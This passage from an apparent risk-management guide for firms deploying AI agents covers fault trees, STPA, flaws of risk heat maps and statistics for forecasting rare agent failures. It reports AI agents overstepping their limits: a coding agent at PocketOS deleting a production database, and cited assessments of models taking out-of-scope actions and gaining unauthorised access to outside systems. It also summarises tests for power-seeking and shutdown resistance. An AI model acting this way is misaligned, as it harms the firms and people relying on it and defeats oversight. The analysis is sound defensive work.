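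The tree can also produce a number. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the conditions are independent, and roughly add at an OR gate if they are rare. Suppose the example firm's agents wrongly try to delete the customer database ten times a year, or once per million actions. Three safeguards stand in the way: the agent's login shouldn't work on the live database, the database should delay deletions, and the backups should be out of reach. Each fails one time in ten. The expected number of successful deletions is then

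10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year,

which matches the 1% assumed for scenario B. These inputs are invented, and the point of the sum is how much depends on independence. If a single administrator credential defeats all three safeguards whenever the agent finds it, and the agent finds it one time in ten, the answer becomes 10 × 0.1, or one deletion a year. Even if only a tenth of the failures of the first safeguard involve such a credential, the firm should expect roughly one deletion a decade. The register would list the same three controls in every case.

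#### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram puts the event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Lines connect them, with controls drawn as barriers across the lines. Oil companies and airlines often use these diagrams because people without training can read them.

For scenario B, the left side would show possible causes of the deletion, including a misread error, an attacker's instruction and a faulty model update, along with barriers such as restricted credentials and a delay on deletions. The right side would show what limits the damage afterward, such as a copy held by another company, a rehearsed recovery and a way for staff to serve customers without the database. A firm that works only on making agents behave neglects the right side. At PocketOS every barrier on the left failed, and copies on the right saved the data. Scenario B assumes that the right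 side fails as well.

A bow-tie diagram doesn't show by itself that two barriers depend on the same credential, so someone has to check each pair for anything that could remove both.

#### System-theoretic hazard analysis

Fault trees and bow-ties encourage people to look for things that break, but at PocketOS very little broke in the usual sense. The token was valid, Railway's system worked as designed, and the command to delete the storage worked correctly.

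System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits such cases better. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first define the losses they want to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, which commands each controller can give and what information it gets back. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out why a controller might do any of these things.

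In the PocketOS case, the dangerous command is "delete volume" when the volume holds live data. An agent might give that command because it misunderstands the system, and the software offered nothing to correct the misunderstanding. Crane complained that no message warned that the volume contained production data. The analysis therefore leads to a specific requirement that the system must check whether a volume is in use before deleting it. Telling the agent to be careful would not meet that requirement.

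STPA takes more time and skill than a bow-tie and doesn't give a probability. A bow-tie is probably enough for most agents, with STPA kept for the few that could cause a fatal loss. None of these methods will reveal a path that nobody in the room knows about. Nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do, so an analysis based on what they believed would have left that out. The firm should bring a list, taken from its systems, of credentials and what each one can do.

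### An attempt to score the paths

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as STPA describe how a system fails without estimating the risk that remains, while statistical methods estimate losses and ignore how they come about. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* tries to combine the two approaches.

They describe a failure as an ordered path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actions, environment and timing. At each layer one of five things goes wrong, such as corruption or delay. The path then gets a score:

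Risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ K

Reachability is how exposed the path is, exploitability is how feasible it is to use that path, and amplification is how far the damage spreads beyond its starting point. K measures how well the controls work. It is the probability of catastrophe within a chosen period without the controls, divided by the probability with them. If controls halve the probability, K is 2.

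The paper applies this to a warehouse robot and to a bank's agent for processing loan documents. For the bank agent, K is 1.339 and the probability of catastrophe with controls is 22.3%, which implies about 30% without them. These probabilities are for a simulation that starts with a failure already under way and lasts three-quarters of a second, so they are not annual. The final scores are about 2.56 million for the robot and 966,000 for the bank agent. Weakening the controls that detect a problem raised the bank agent's score the most.

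The example firm could borrow the definition of K, under which a control counts only if it changes the probability of catastrophe on the path in question. A refund cap has a K of 1 for scenario B because it doesn't change that probability. A separate backup that works nine times out of ten has a K of 10.

The scores would be of little use to the firm's board. Karim and colleagues state that they are not in money or any other unit of loss and are good only for comparisons, so the board could not measure a score of 966,000 against the $150 million the firm can absorb. The formula's inputs come mostly from expert judgement, and the model treats the factors on the top line as independent. The model also assumes an attacker, and there was none at PocketOS. Because the formula multiplies frequency by severity, it can, like expected loss, give a frequent small loss the same score as a rare fatal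 one.

### The risk register at the Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. JNRC's *Learning Opportunity Notification (LON)* (2022), a summary for the London insurance market, records 11 deaths, about 5 million barrels of spilled oil and an insured loss of $685 million on the rig.

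The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) found that the well team's risk register "did not include safety as an element". The team was meant to use the register to identify potential problems and their consequences, but it covered only the effects on time and cost. It listed a loss of well control, which is how the disaster began, as a cost risk and did not indicate that people might die.

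Measuring only cost doesn't fully explain the gap, because a blowout is also expensive. The insured loss on the rig alone was nearly five times the $142 million that BP had spent on the well. Someone who had traced the failure to its final consequences and priced them all would have put a blowout far above any delay. But the rig belonged to Transocean, and much of the other harm fell on workers and people along the coast. A register limited to one company's drilling budget could leave all of that out. This is why Scenario B's entry has a separate line for harm to others. At PocketOS, too, much of the immediate trouble fell on the car rental firms.

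The team also seems to have stopped using the register once drilling began. The National Commission found no indication that the team used it after that, though BP's team leader testified that they used one throughout. Almost every decision that the investigators linked to the blowout came after drilling began. BP required outside experts to review a well's plan before drilling but had no such review during it. The investigators listed nine decisions that increased the risk. All nine had a safer alternative, and seven saved time on a rig that cost about $533,000 a day. The team tended to solve each problem separately. For example, it designed a cement job that reduced the chance of losing fluid into the rock but made the cement more likely to fail.

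A firm with agents could easily repeat this pattern. It reviews an agent carefully before launch. Over the next six months, one team gives the agent a new credential, another moves the backups to a cheaper location, and the supplier changes the model. Each change may be reasonable on its own, but together they may create scenario B. The review line in the entry is meant to catch this, but it works only if somebody has to reopen the entry before making a change.

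Warnings from elsewhere can also fail to reach the right people. Four months before Macondo, a Transocean crew in the North Sea had a similar near miss, in which a barrier failed after passing its test. The company sent a detailed warning only to its North Sea staff, under a title about "upper completion", a later stage of work on a well. A Transocean manager in the Gulf admitted that drilling crews might not read a document with that title. Similarly, the head of a refunds team could see a report about a "coding agent" at PocketOS and assume it was irrelevant, even if their own agent could reach the same kind of credential.

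The comparison has limits. It doesn't show that a better register would have prevented the blowout. The commission's investigators blamed broader failures of management, including poor communication, training and supervision, and a line about safety in a spreadsheet that nobody opened would have changed nothing. The oil industry also knew about blowouts and had built equipment to stop them, so ignorance doesn't explain why the register left out safety. Many firms, however, have used agents for only a year or two and may not know how those agents can fail.

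The two cases differ most in speed. The Macondo crew had hours to notice the danger. A pressure test that afternoon showed oil and gas were leaking into the well, but the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation, and the crew then missed further signs in the last hour. Better training or a phone call to engineers on shore might have saved the rig. At PocketOS, nobody had time to make such a call between the agent's command and the deletion. The controls in an entry for a fast agent therefore can't depend on someone noticing that something is wrong.

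## Rating a rare, severe failure on a heat map

Once scenario B has a full entry in the register, the example firm has to rate it against its other risks. It uses the common five-by-five grid, on which staff multiply the two scores, with these bands:

| Band | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 2% | under $1 million |
| 2 | 2 to 10% | $1 to 3 million |
| 3 | 10 to 50% | $3 to 10 million |
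| 4 | 50 to 90% | $10 to 50 million |
| 5 | over 90% | over $50 million |

Firms choose their own colour cut-offs. Suppose this one treats a score of 5 or less as green, 6 to 14 as amber, and 15 or more as red.

Wrong refunds (scenario A) happen every year and cost $500,000 in total, so they score 5 × 1 = 5. The deletion of the database and its backups (scenario B) has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $200 million, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. The supplier outage (scenario C) has a 20% chance and would cost $5 million, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9.

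The outage ranks first, in amber, and the deletion (B) ties with the refunds in green, but B should rank first on both expected loss and the threat to the firm. Staff applied the method correctly, and a better estimate of the loss wouldn't have helped. No risk with a likelihood under 2% can score more than 5, so B would be green even if it cost $200 billion.

### Very different risks in one cell

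In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox describes how heat maps can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. He calls this defect range compression.

Two more risks that belong in B's cell both score 5. One is a 0.01% annual chance of losing $60 million, an expected loss of $6,000 a year. The other is a 1.9% annual chance of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $38 million a year, which is more than 6,000 times as large. The firm could survive losing $60 million, but $2 billion is 13 times what it can absorb.

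Range compression affects every cell, but it is much worse in B's. The expected losses in C's cell run from $300,000 (10% of $3 million) to $5 million (50% of $10 million), a factor of about 17. The range in B's cell is unbounded because its likelihood band goes down to zero and its severity band has no upper limit.

Cox calculates that a typical heat map can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A firm's risks are not randomly chosen, so a firm can't infer from this how often its own heat map is wrong.

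### Cox's theorem

A firm might try to solve the problem by recolouring the grid so that B's cell is red. Cox proved that this can't work if the colours are meant to reflect expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post on the proof, explains the argument. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the true size of a risk is their product. Cox then sets three conditions, or axioms, for a sensible colouring:

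- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** If a risk grows in both probability and severity until it moves from green to red, it passes through an intermediate colour on the way.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can achieve this exactly, because risks of equal size lie along a curve and cells have straight edges. Cox therefore applies the rule only to red and green. A cell may have an intermediate colour if it lies between a red and a green cell, or if some of its risks are as large as red ones and others as small as green ones.

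Two preliminary results, or lemmas, follow from weak consistency. The first is that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. On the example firm's grid, an edge at $10 million separates two cells in the 10 to 50% row. A 45% chance of losing $9 million falls in the left cell and has an expected loss of $4.05 million. A 12% chance of losing $11 million falls in the right cell and has an expected loss of $1.32 million. If the left cell were green and the right one red, the red risk would have a smaller expected loss than the green one. The same problem arises at every edge, so a consistent grid needs at least three colours.

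The second lemma is that no cell in the lowest-likelihood row or the lowest-severity column can be red. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so every cell in that row contains some risks with almost no expected loss. B's cell, for example, contains a one-in-a-million chance of losing $60 million, an expected loss of $60 a year. The cell for the lowest likelihood and lowest severity has to be green, and it contains a 1% chance of losing $500,000, an expected loss of $5,000. If B's cell were red, the $60 risk would outrank the $5,000 one.

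By Cox's theorem, any grid that satisfies all three axioms has green throughout its lowest-likelihood row and lowest-severity column, and no red in the next row and column. A tail risk in the lowest row can therefore never be red, however large the loss. A three-by-three or four-by-four grid with three colours has only one permissible colouring.

The example firm's grid differs from Cox's only in that its top severity band has no upper limit. B's cell therefore contains some risks as large as any red one, so the third axiom would allow the cell to be amber, but the second lemma still rules out red.

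The theorem is about grids meant to rank risks by expected loss, so it doesn't show that a firm would be wrong to colour B red for some other reason, such as the threat to its survival. But a firm that does so has to give up weak consistency, because some red risks will have smaller expected losses than some green ones.

### When the ranking is worse than chance

Cox found that heat maps can rank risks worse than chance when more severe risks tend to be less likely. A coarse rating could still be useful if it usually put larger risks above smaller ones.

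Suppose the example firm also faces a 6% chance of a data centre fire that would cost $25 million.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: supplier outage | 20% | $5 million | 3 × 3 = 9 | $1 million |
| Data centre fire | 6% | $25 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $1.5 million |
| B: database and backups deleted | 1% | $200 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | $2 million |

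The scores put all three pairs of these risks in the wrong order, whereas a random ranking would get half the pairs right on average.

If one risk is both likelier and more severe than another, almost any grid will rank them correctly or give them the same rating. Ranking is harder when one risk is likelier and the other is more severe, because the correct order depends on the size of each difference. B is one-twentieth as likely as C but 40 times as severe, so its expected loss is twice as large. On the grid, B's likelihood score is 1 and C's is 3, a factor of 3, while B's severity score is 5 and C's is 3, a factor of only 1.67. The scores therefore understate the difference in severity far more than the difference in likelihood.

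Eight to Late describes negative correlation as quite common, and we should expect it in a risk register because a risk that is both frequent and ruinous either gets fixed or puts the firm out of business. The ruinous risks that remain on the list are therefore mostly rare. On some lists, however, a grid does no worse than chance. If the firm added the wrong refunds to this list, the grid would correctly rank both the outage and the fire above them.

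### Heat maps in the oil industry

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended heat maps and showed them in use. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules.

The paper's main example, adapted from a trade magazine article on drilling hazards, rates three possible outcomes after a well starts losing drilling fluid, using six bands on each scale.

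| Outcome | Chance | Cost | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1 to 5 million | 20 | 1 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5 to 20 million | 15 | 2 |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | 12 | 3 |

The blowout, the kind of accident that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, ranks last. The top severity band starts at $20 million, so a blowout that cost $50 billion, roughly what that accident cost BP, would also score 12. A 5% chance of losing $50 billion has an expected loss of $2.5 billion, about 2,000 times that of the fluid losses.

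Thomas and colleagues then reversed the numbering, as five of the 30 papers do, so that 1 stood for the worst band and the lowest product was the most urgent. This change alone moved the blowout from last place to first.

The example firm's grid is just as unstable.

| Method | A | B | C | Most urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, with 5 as the worst band | 5 | 5 | 9 | C |
| Multiply, with 1 as the worst band | 5 | 5 | 9 | A and B tie |
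| Add, with 5 as the worst band | 6 | 6 | 6 | All three tie |
| Multiply, with 5 as the worst band and the lowest likelihood band ending at 0.5% | 5 | 10 | 9 | B |

None of these methods is more correct than the others. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that band numbers are ranks, like places in a race, so adding or multiplying them is meaningless. The last method rates B correctly only because its boundary happens to fall below 1%.

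Many people also distort the ratings by avoiding the ends of a scale, where both of a tail risk's ratings belong. Thomas and colleagues could check this in six of the papers, where 83% of the likelihood scores and 52% of the severity scores were in the middle of the range. If staff at the example firm moved B's likelihood from 1 to 2 because 1 seemed too extreme, B would score 10 and rank above the outage. If they also moved its severity from 5 to 4, B would score 8 and drop below the outage again.

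Verbal labels do not solve this. One paper defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another as more than once in ten years. One described an "improbable" event as unrealistic, and another as one that would take a rare combination of factors. The PocketOS deletion, which did happen, fits the second definition of "improbable" quite well.

This review shows that specialists who recommended heat maps to their colleagues regularly used the maps inconsistently. It covers published grids, not the decisions companies made with them, so it doesn't show that a heat map caused any accident.

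### How people read heat maps

A badly designed grid would do less harm if readers corrected for its flaws. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested this understanding with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks, either on a grid or in a short text. Each band on the grid stood for a value about five times that of the band before. Participants then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

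The first experiment randomly assigned 1,426 people to one of four formats. The average scores out of 18 were 7.60 for an ordinary grid, 7.20 for a grid with square cells, 7.75 for a grid whose cells grew larger towards the severe end, and 7.21 for text alone. Only the grid with growing cells did significantly better than text alone, and the difference was small.

In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, the researchers also varied the numbers on the scales. Some participants saw the usual 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The first group averaged 7.61 and the second 10.39. The second group still did better when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the numbers off the scale.

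This is good evidence that the 1-to-5 labels mislead people, even after someone has explained them. At the example firm, B's severity label is 5 and C's is 3, but B's loss is 40 times C's. Writing typical dollar amounts on the scale would be an easy improvement, but it would not fully solve the problem, since even the better group answered only 58% of the questions correctly.

The participants were members of the public, and few had used heat maps before. Those who had used them did comparatively well with the ordinary design, so managers might gain less from new labels. The experiments also didn't test colours, which are often the first thing a reader notices.

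Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that heat maps lead to better decisions. Weather services use similar grids to decide when to issue warnings. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) report that the field lacks objective methods for checking whether such warnings were right.

### Logarithmic scales

One proposed repair is to make each band a fixed multiple of the one before. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that such logarithmic scales are better at telling apart risks that differ greatly in size. The example firm could use these bands:

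| Band | Likelihood in a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.03% | under $1 million |
| 2 | 0.03 to 0.3% | $1 to 10 million |
| 3 | 0.3 to 3% | $10 to 100 million |
| 4 | 3 to 30% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | over 30% | over $1 billion |

Staff would now add the two band numbers. Each band is ten times the one below it, so adding the numbers corresponds to multiplying likelihood by loss. The refunds score 5 + 1 = 6, the deletion (B) scores 3 + 4 = 7, and the outage scores 4 + 2 = 6, so the deletion ranks first. The two risks that shared B's cell on the old grid now get different scores. The 0.01% chance of losing $60 million scores 4, and the 1.9% chance of losing $2 billion scores 8.

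This is an improvement, and a firm that wants to keep its heat map should probably make the change. Some range compression remains because each band covers a factor of ten, so expected losses within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100. In B's new cell, they run from $300,000 to $30 million.

The larger difficulty is that staff have to know the right power of ten for B's likelihood. If the true figure were 0.1% instead of 1%, B would score 6 and tie with the other two. B also leads by only one point, and a score of 7 doesn't show that the event would destroy the firm.

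Nijs Jan Duijm, a Danish safety researcher, suggested in *Safety Science* in 2015 replacing the cells with a diagram that has continuous scales. Each risk would then appear at its estimated probability and loss, which would eliminate range compression. But plotting B as a single point at 1% would make that estimate look like a measurement.

### Marking weak knowledge

The risk researcher Terje Aven has long argued that a probability should come with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. On a heat map, a firm can mark the evidence for each risk as strong, moderate or weak. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (2016) reviews several ways of drawing such marks. Researchers still disagree about how to grade the evidence, and Goerlandt and Reniers respond to Aven and his colleague Roger Flage on that question in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative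 risk analyses* (2017).

The example firm has strong evidence for A, which it can count in its logs, and moderate evidence for C, since it has probably had a few supplier outages. Marking the evidence for B as weak would warn readers not to treat its assumed 1% like the other two figures.

A mark changes a decision only if the firm attaches a rule to it, such as raising the likelihood of any weakly supported risk by one band. On the original grid, B would then score 2 × 5 = 10 and come first. But the evidence about rare agent failures is nearly always weak, so the rule would raise nearly all of them and couldn't help the firm choose between them.

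### Letting severity override the score

A firm can also rate a large enough loss red whatever its likelihood. Some grids do this in part. In the one Krisper reproduces from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, a "remote" catastrophe rates high and an "improbable" one rates medium. That is more than Cox's theorem allows, but B's rating would depend on which of the two words staff chose for a 1% chance. If they chose "improbable", B would tie with the refunds again, because the standard also rates frequent but negligible harm medium.

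#### ARC

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) leaves likelihood out. It scores an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, system reach, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, where the suggested controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval.

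The single-3 rule works well on scenario B. An agent that can delete the customer database and its backups would score 3 for reversibility and 3 for data sensitivity. If it scored 1 on the other ten dimensions, its average would be 1.33, below the 1.5 that ARC treats as a sign of medium risk. The rule still puts it in the top tier, without requiring a probability estimate.

Too many agents qualify for ARC's top tier. When Liu and colleagues apply ARC to typical examples of seven kinds of AI system, four land in the top tier and none in the lowest. One of the four is a decision-support tool that only advises people, but it qualifies because it handles sensitive data.

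An agent that makes payments is in the middle tier, but this appears to be an error. Liu and colleagues gave it a 1 for its authority to act, but their definitions reserve a 1 for agents that can only read or advise and give a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions. Under those definitions, the example firm's refund agent would also be in the top tier. ARC would then tie the agents behind A and B in its top tier, whereas the heat map tied A and B in green.

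Liu and colleagues expect some readers to object that ARC is too restrictive. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that early warnings give developers time to add safeguards. This is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't help a firm decide which agents in the top risk tier to deal with first.

#### AURA

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, do use an average. AURA rates individual actions, and it can do so while the agent is running, before the action takes place. A language model gives the action a score between 0 and 1 on each relevant dimension, such as privacy or reversibility, and people can review the scores. If each dimension *d* has a weight *u* and a score *s*, the overall result is

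100 × (sum of *u* × *s*) ÷ (sum of *u*).

This is a slight simplification, because AURA also averages over the contexts in which the action takes place. In the sample settings, the system automatically approves actions that score under 30 and refers those that score over 60 to a person.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database, and AURA scores the action on ten equally weighted dimensions. Reversibility gets the worst possible score, 1, and the other nine get 0.1 each. The result is 19, so the sample settings would approve the deletion.

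Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem and add a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, which would be 54 out of 100 in this example. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the spread is high. But the sample thresholds don't use that measure, so a firm would have to add a rule that does. AURA allows such rules, including ones that block an action outright. For an agent that can delete a database in seconds, a fixed rule against deleting backups would be more reliable than any average.

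#### A threshold in dollars

The example firm would rank events better with the $75 million threshold suggested earlier than with either scheme, because the threshold depends on the size of the loss and not on general properties of the agent. The drawback is that it would misrank some events, as Cox's theorem predicts. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing $80 million would be red, with an expected loss of $80 a year, while the outage would stay amber with an expected loss of $1 million. The firm can accept a few such misrankings if its engineers have confirmed how each red event could happen.

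### Heat maps as a way to start a discussion

Many practitioners accept much of this criticism and use heat maps anyway. Talbot (2018), an experienced risk consultant, writes that a heat map can prompt a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also objects that critics such as Cox study the grid in isolation, while the people who use it bring their own knowledge to it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the method partly because it shows senior managers the main risks without too much detail.

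Thomas and colleagues concede that heat maps may be better than nothing, since any method that makes people discuss risks will help. For example, if the example firm's engineers met to rate scenario B, one of them might ask whether the agent's credential reaches the backups, and that question would be more useful than any score.

But the score also affects what people discuss. A meeting that takes the highest scores first would begin with the supplier outage and might never reach the deletion. A summary that omits green risks to spare senior managers the detail would omit B. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when practitioners defended heat maps as good communication tools, Reidar Bratvold, one of Thomas's co-authors, answered that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation."

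The firm could keep the meeting but have staff start with the events that could cost more than $75 million, reading each full register entry before anyone proposes a likelihood. They would use the grid only for the remaining risks, where a wrong ranking would lose the firm money but not threaten its survival.

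## Estimating how often an agent will fail badly

The register entry for scenario B, in which an agent deletes the customer database and its backups, lists a probability of 1% a year, marked as a judgement. The firm could try to improve this estimate with its own logs, tests of the agent, expert opinion or information from its supplier. All four can help, but the logs help much less than a manager might expect.

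### What a clean record proves

Suppose the firm's agents take 10 million actions in a year without deleting the database. If each action independently has the same small probability *p* of causing a deletion, the chance of *n* actions without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate of a failure that has not occurred in *n* trials.

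For the example firm, 3/*n* is three database deletions per 10 million actions, or three a year. A year without a deletion therefore rules out only rates above three a year, which nobody expected anyway. To show that the rate is below 1% a year, or one per billion actions, the firm would need 3 billion actions without a deletion.

| Length of clean record | Actions | Upper bound on deletions per year |
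|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.5 million | 12 |
| One year | 10 million | 3 |
| Ten years | 100 million | 0.3 |
| 300 years | 3 billion | 0.01 |

The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, so the firm shouldn't write "three a year" in its register as an estimate. A year without a deletion does very little to narrow the range. The firm has a 99% chance of such a year if the annual probability of a deletion is 1%, and a 90% chance if it is 10%. A manager who began the year thinking those two probabilities equally likely, and then saw no deletions, should be only about 52% confident in the lower one.

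Even this weak result depends on the agent staying the same. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the firm has to restart its count each time, and its bound never falls below 12 a year. The new model may be similar enough to the old one for the firm to continue the count, but the estimate then relies on that judgement as well as on the count.

A past failure rate is a reliable guide only if the agent's work stays the same too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The testers had turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.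 A firm shouldn't expect an agent that issues refunds to fail at this rate, but if it gives the agent new tools, it can't assume that the old rate still applies.

Attackers more directly violate the formula's assumption that each action is a random draw from ordinary work. An attacker looks for an email that makes the agent misbehave, then sends it repeatedly. The agent's record on millions of harmless emails is little evidence of how it will respond to that one.

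Failures may also share a cause, which a later section discusses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in evaluations that one partner had built, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, so counting them as independent failures would be misleading.

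The same investigation shows that a clean record depends on how thorough the search was. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the fourth because the scan left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The example firm would notice if its database disappeared, but it might not notice an agent's failed attempt to delete it, which is the more useful event to count.

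A clean record still has some value. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident added to its confidence that the risk was low. With a widely used model, *n* grows quickly, so a few weeks without a major incident can rule out frequent disasters, but not an event that would hit one customer in a hundred each year, particularly if customers keep such events private.

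### Forecasting from near misses in tests

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to learn more from a test that finds no failures.

A language model's answers to the same request can vary from run to run. If a tester sends a model a forbidden request 1,000 times, it might refuse 998 times and comply twice. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a single response to it shows the behaviour being tested for, here about 0.2%. Measuring this probability can reveal a risk of failure that a tester who sent the request only once would almost certainly miss.

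Much of the risk comes from the few queries that are most likely to make an agent fail badly. Users who send 100,000 queries will send about one from the worst 0.001%, but a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none that bad. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely that one query is to cause a failure by extrapolating from the worst queries in the test set.

They take the pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution they came from. Jones and colleagues expect one of these, the Gumbel pattern, once they have converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

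score = −log(−log *p*)

In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

log(share of queries above the score) = *a* × score + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. The worst query in *n* corresponds to a share of 1/*n*, so the line gives that query's expected score for any *n*. They then convert this score back into a probability.

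In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries moves log *p* closer to zero by the same proportion. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third each time, from −9 to −6 to −4.

| Worst query in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
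| 1 million | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test that sends each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find no failures. A million queries would include one that causes the failure about once in every 60 times it is sent.

The method can also forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen elicitation probability, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. If the elicitation probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the aggregate risk is

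1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The example firm needs this quantity, which can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. Ten million actions a year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a deletion, add up to the 1% annual chance assumed for scenario B.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the first set of tests, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions on how to make it. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against the results from much larger numbers of queries. They also compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of concentrating on the worst ten.

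In the second set, they gave a model 100,000 different standing instructions of the kind a business might write, such as to act as a sales assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions to see whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

| What they forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for dangerous instructions | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
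| Chance of at least one dangerous output, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a dangerous keyword | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

The extreme-value method was much better than the log-normal method, but a factor of 20 or 50 is a large error for a risk manager. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The extreme-value method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Overestimates are safer, although they could lead a firm to spend too much on controls.

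The advantage was smaller when no standing instruction in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, a case that matters to a firm with a clean record. The average error in the highest probability was then 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and that set may be too small to show the true shape of the tail. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. They assumed that the test queries resembled real ones, but they warn that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model. A model might also behave differently in open-ended work than on multiple-choice questions.

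To apply the method, the example firm would build a copy of its systems with fake data, draw 10,000 tasks from its logs, and run each one many times to see how often the agent tried to delete something. Going from 10,000 tasks to a year's 10 million actions is a thousandfold extrapolation, the largest that Jones and colleagues tested. Measuring the probability of a deletion attempt on each task is harder. Running each task 100 times would take a million runs, and 100 runs per task can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in 10,000. For most of their tests, the researchers avoided repeated runs by reading the probability of a particular output directly from the model. A customer usually can't do that for a long series of actions by a commercial agent.

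#### Situations the test never includes

Extrapolation works only if the worst cases in the test are milder versions of the worst cases in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, gives a formula for when this goes wrong. Suppose a fraction ε of tasks belongs to a rare type that fails in its own way. The probability that a test of *m* tasks contains none of them, while a deployment of *N* tasks contains at least one, is approximately

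e^(−*m*ε) × (1 − e^(−*N*ε)).

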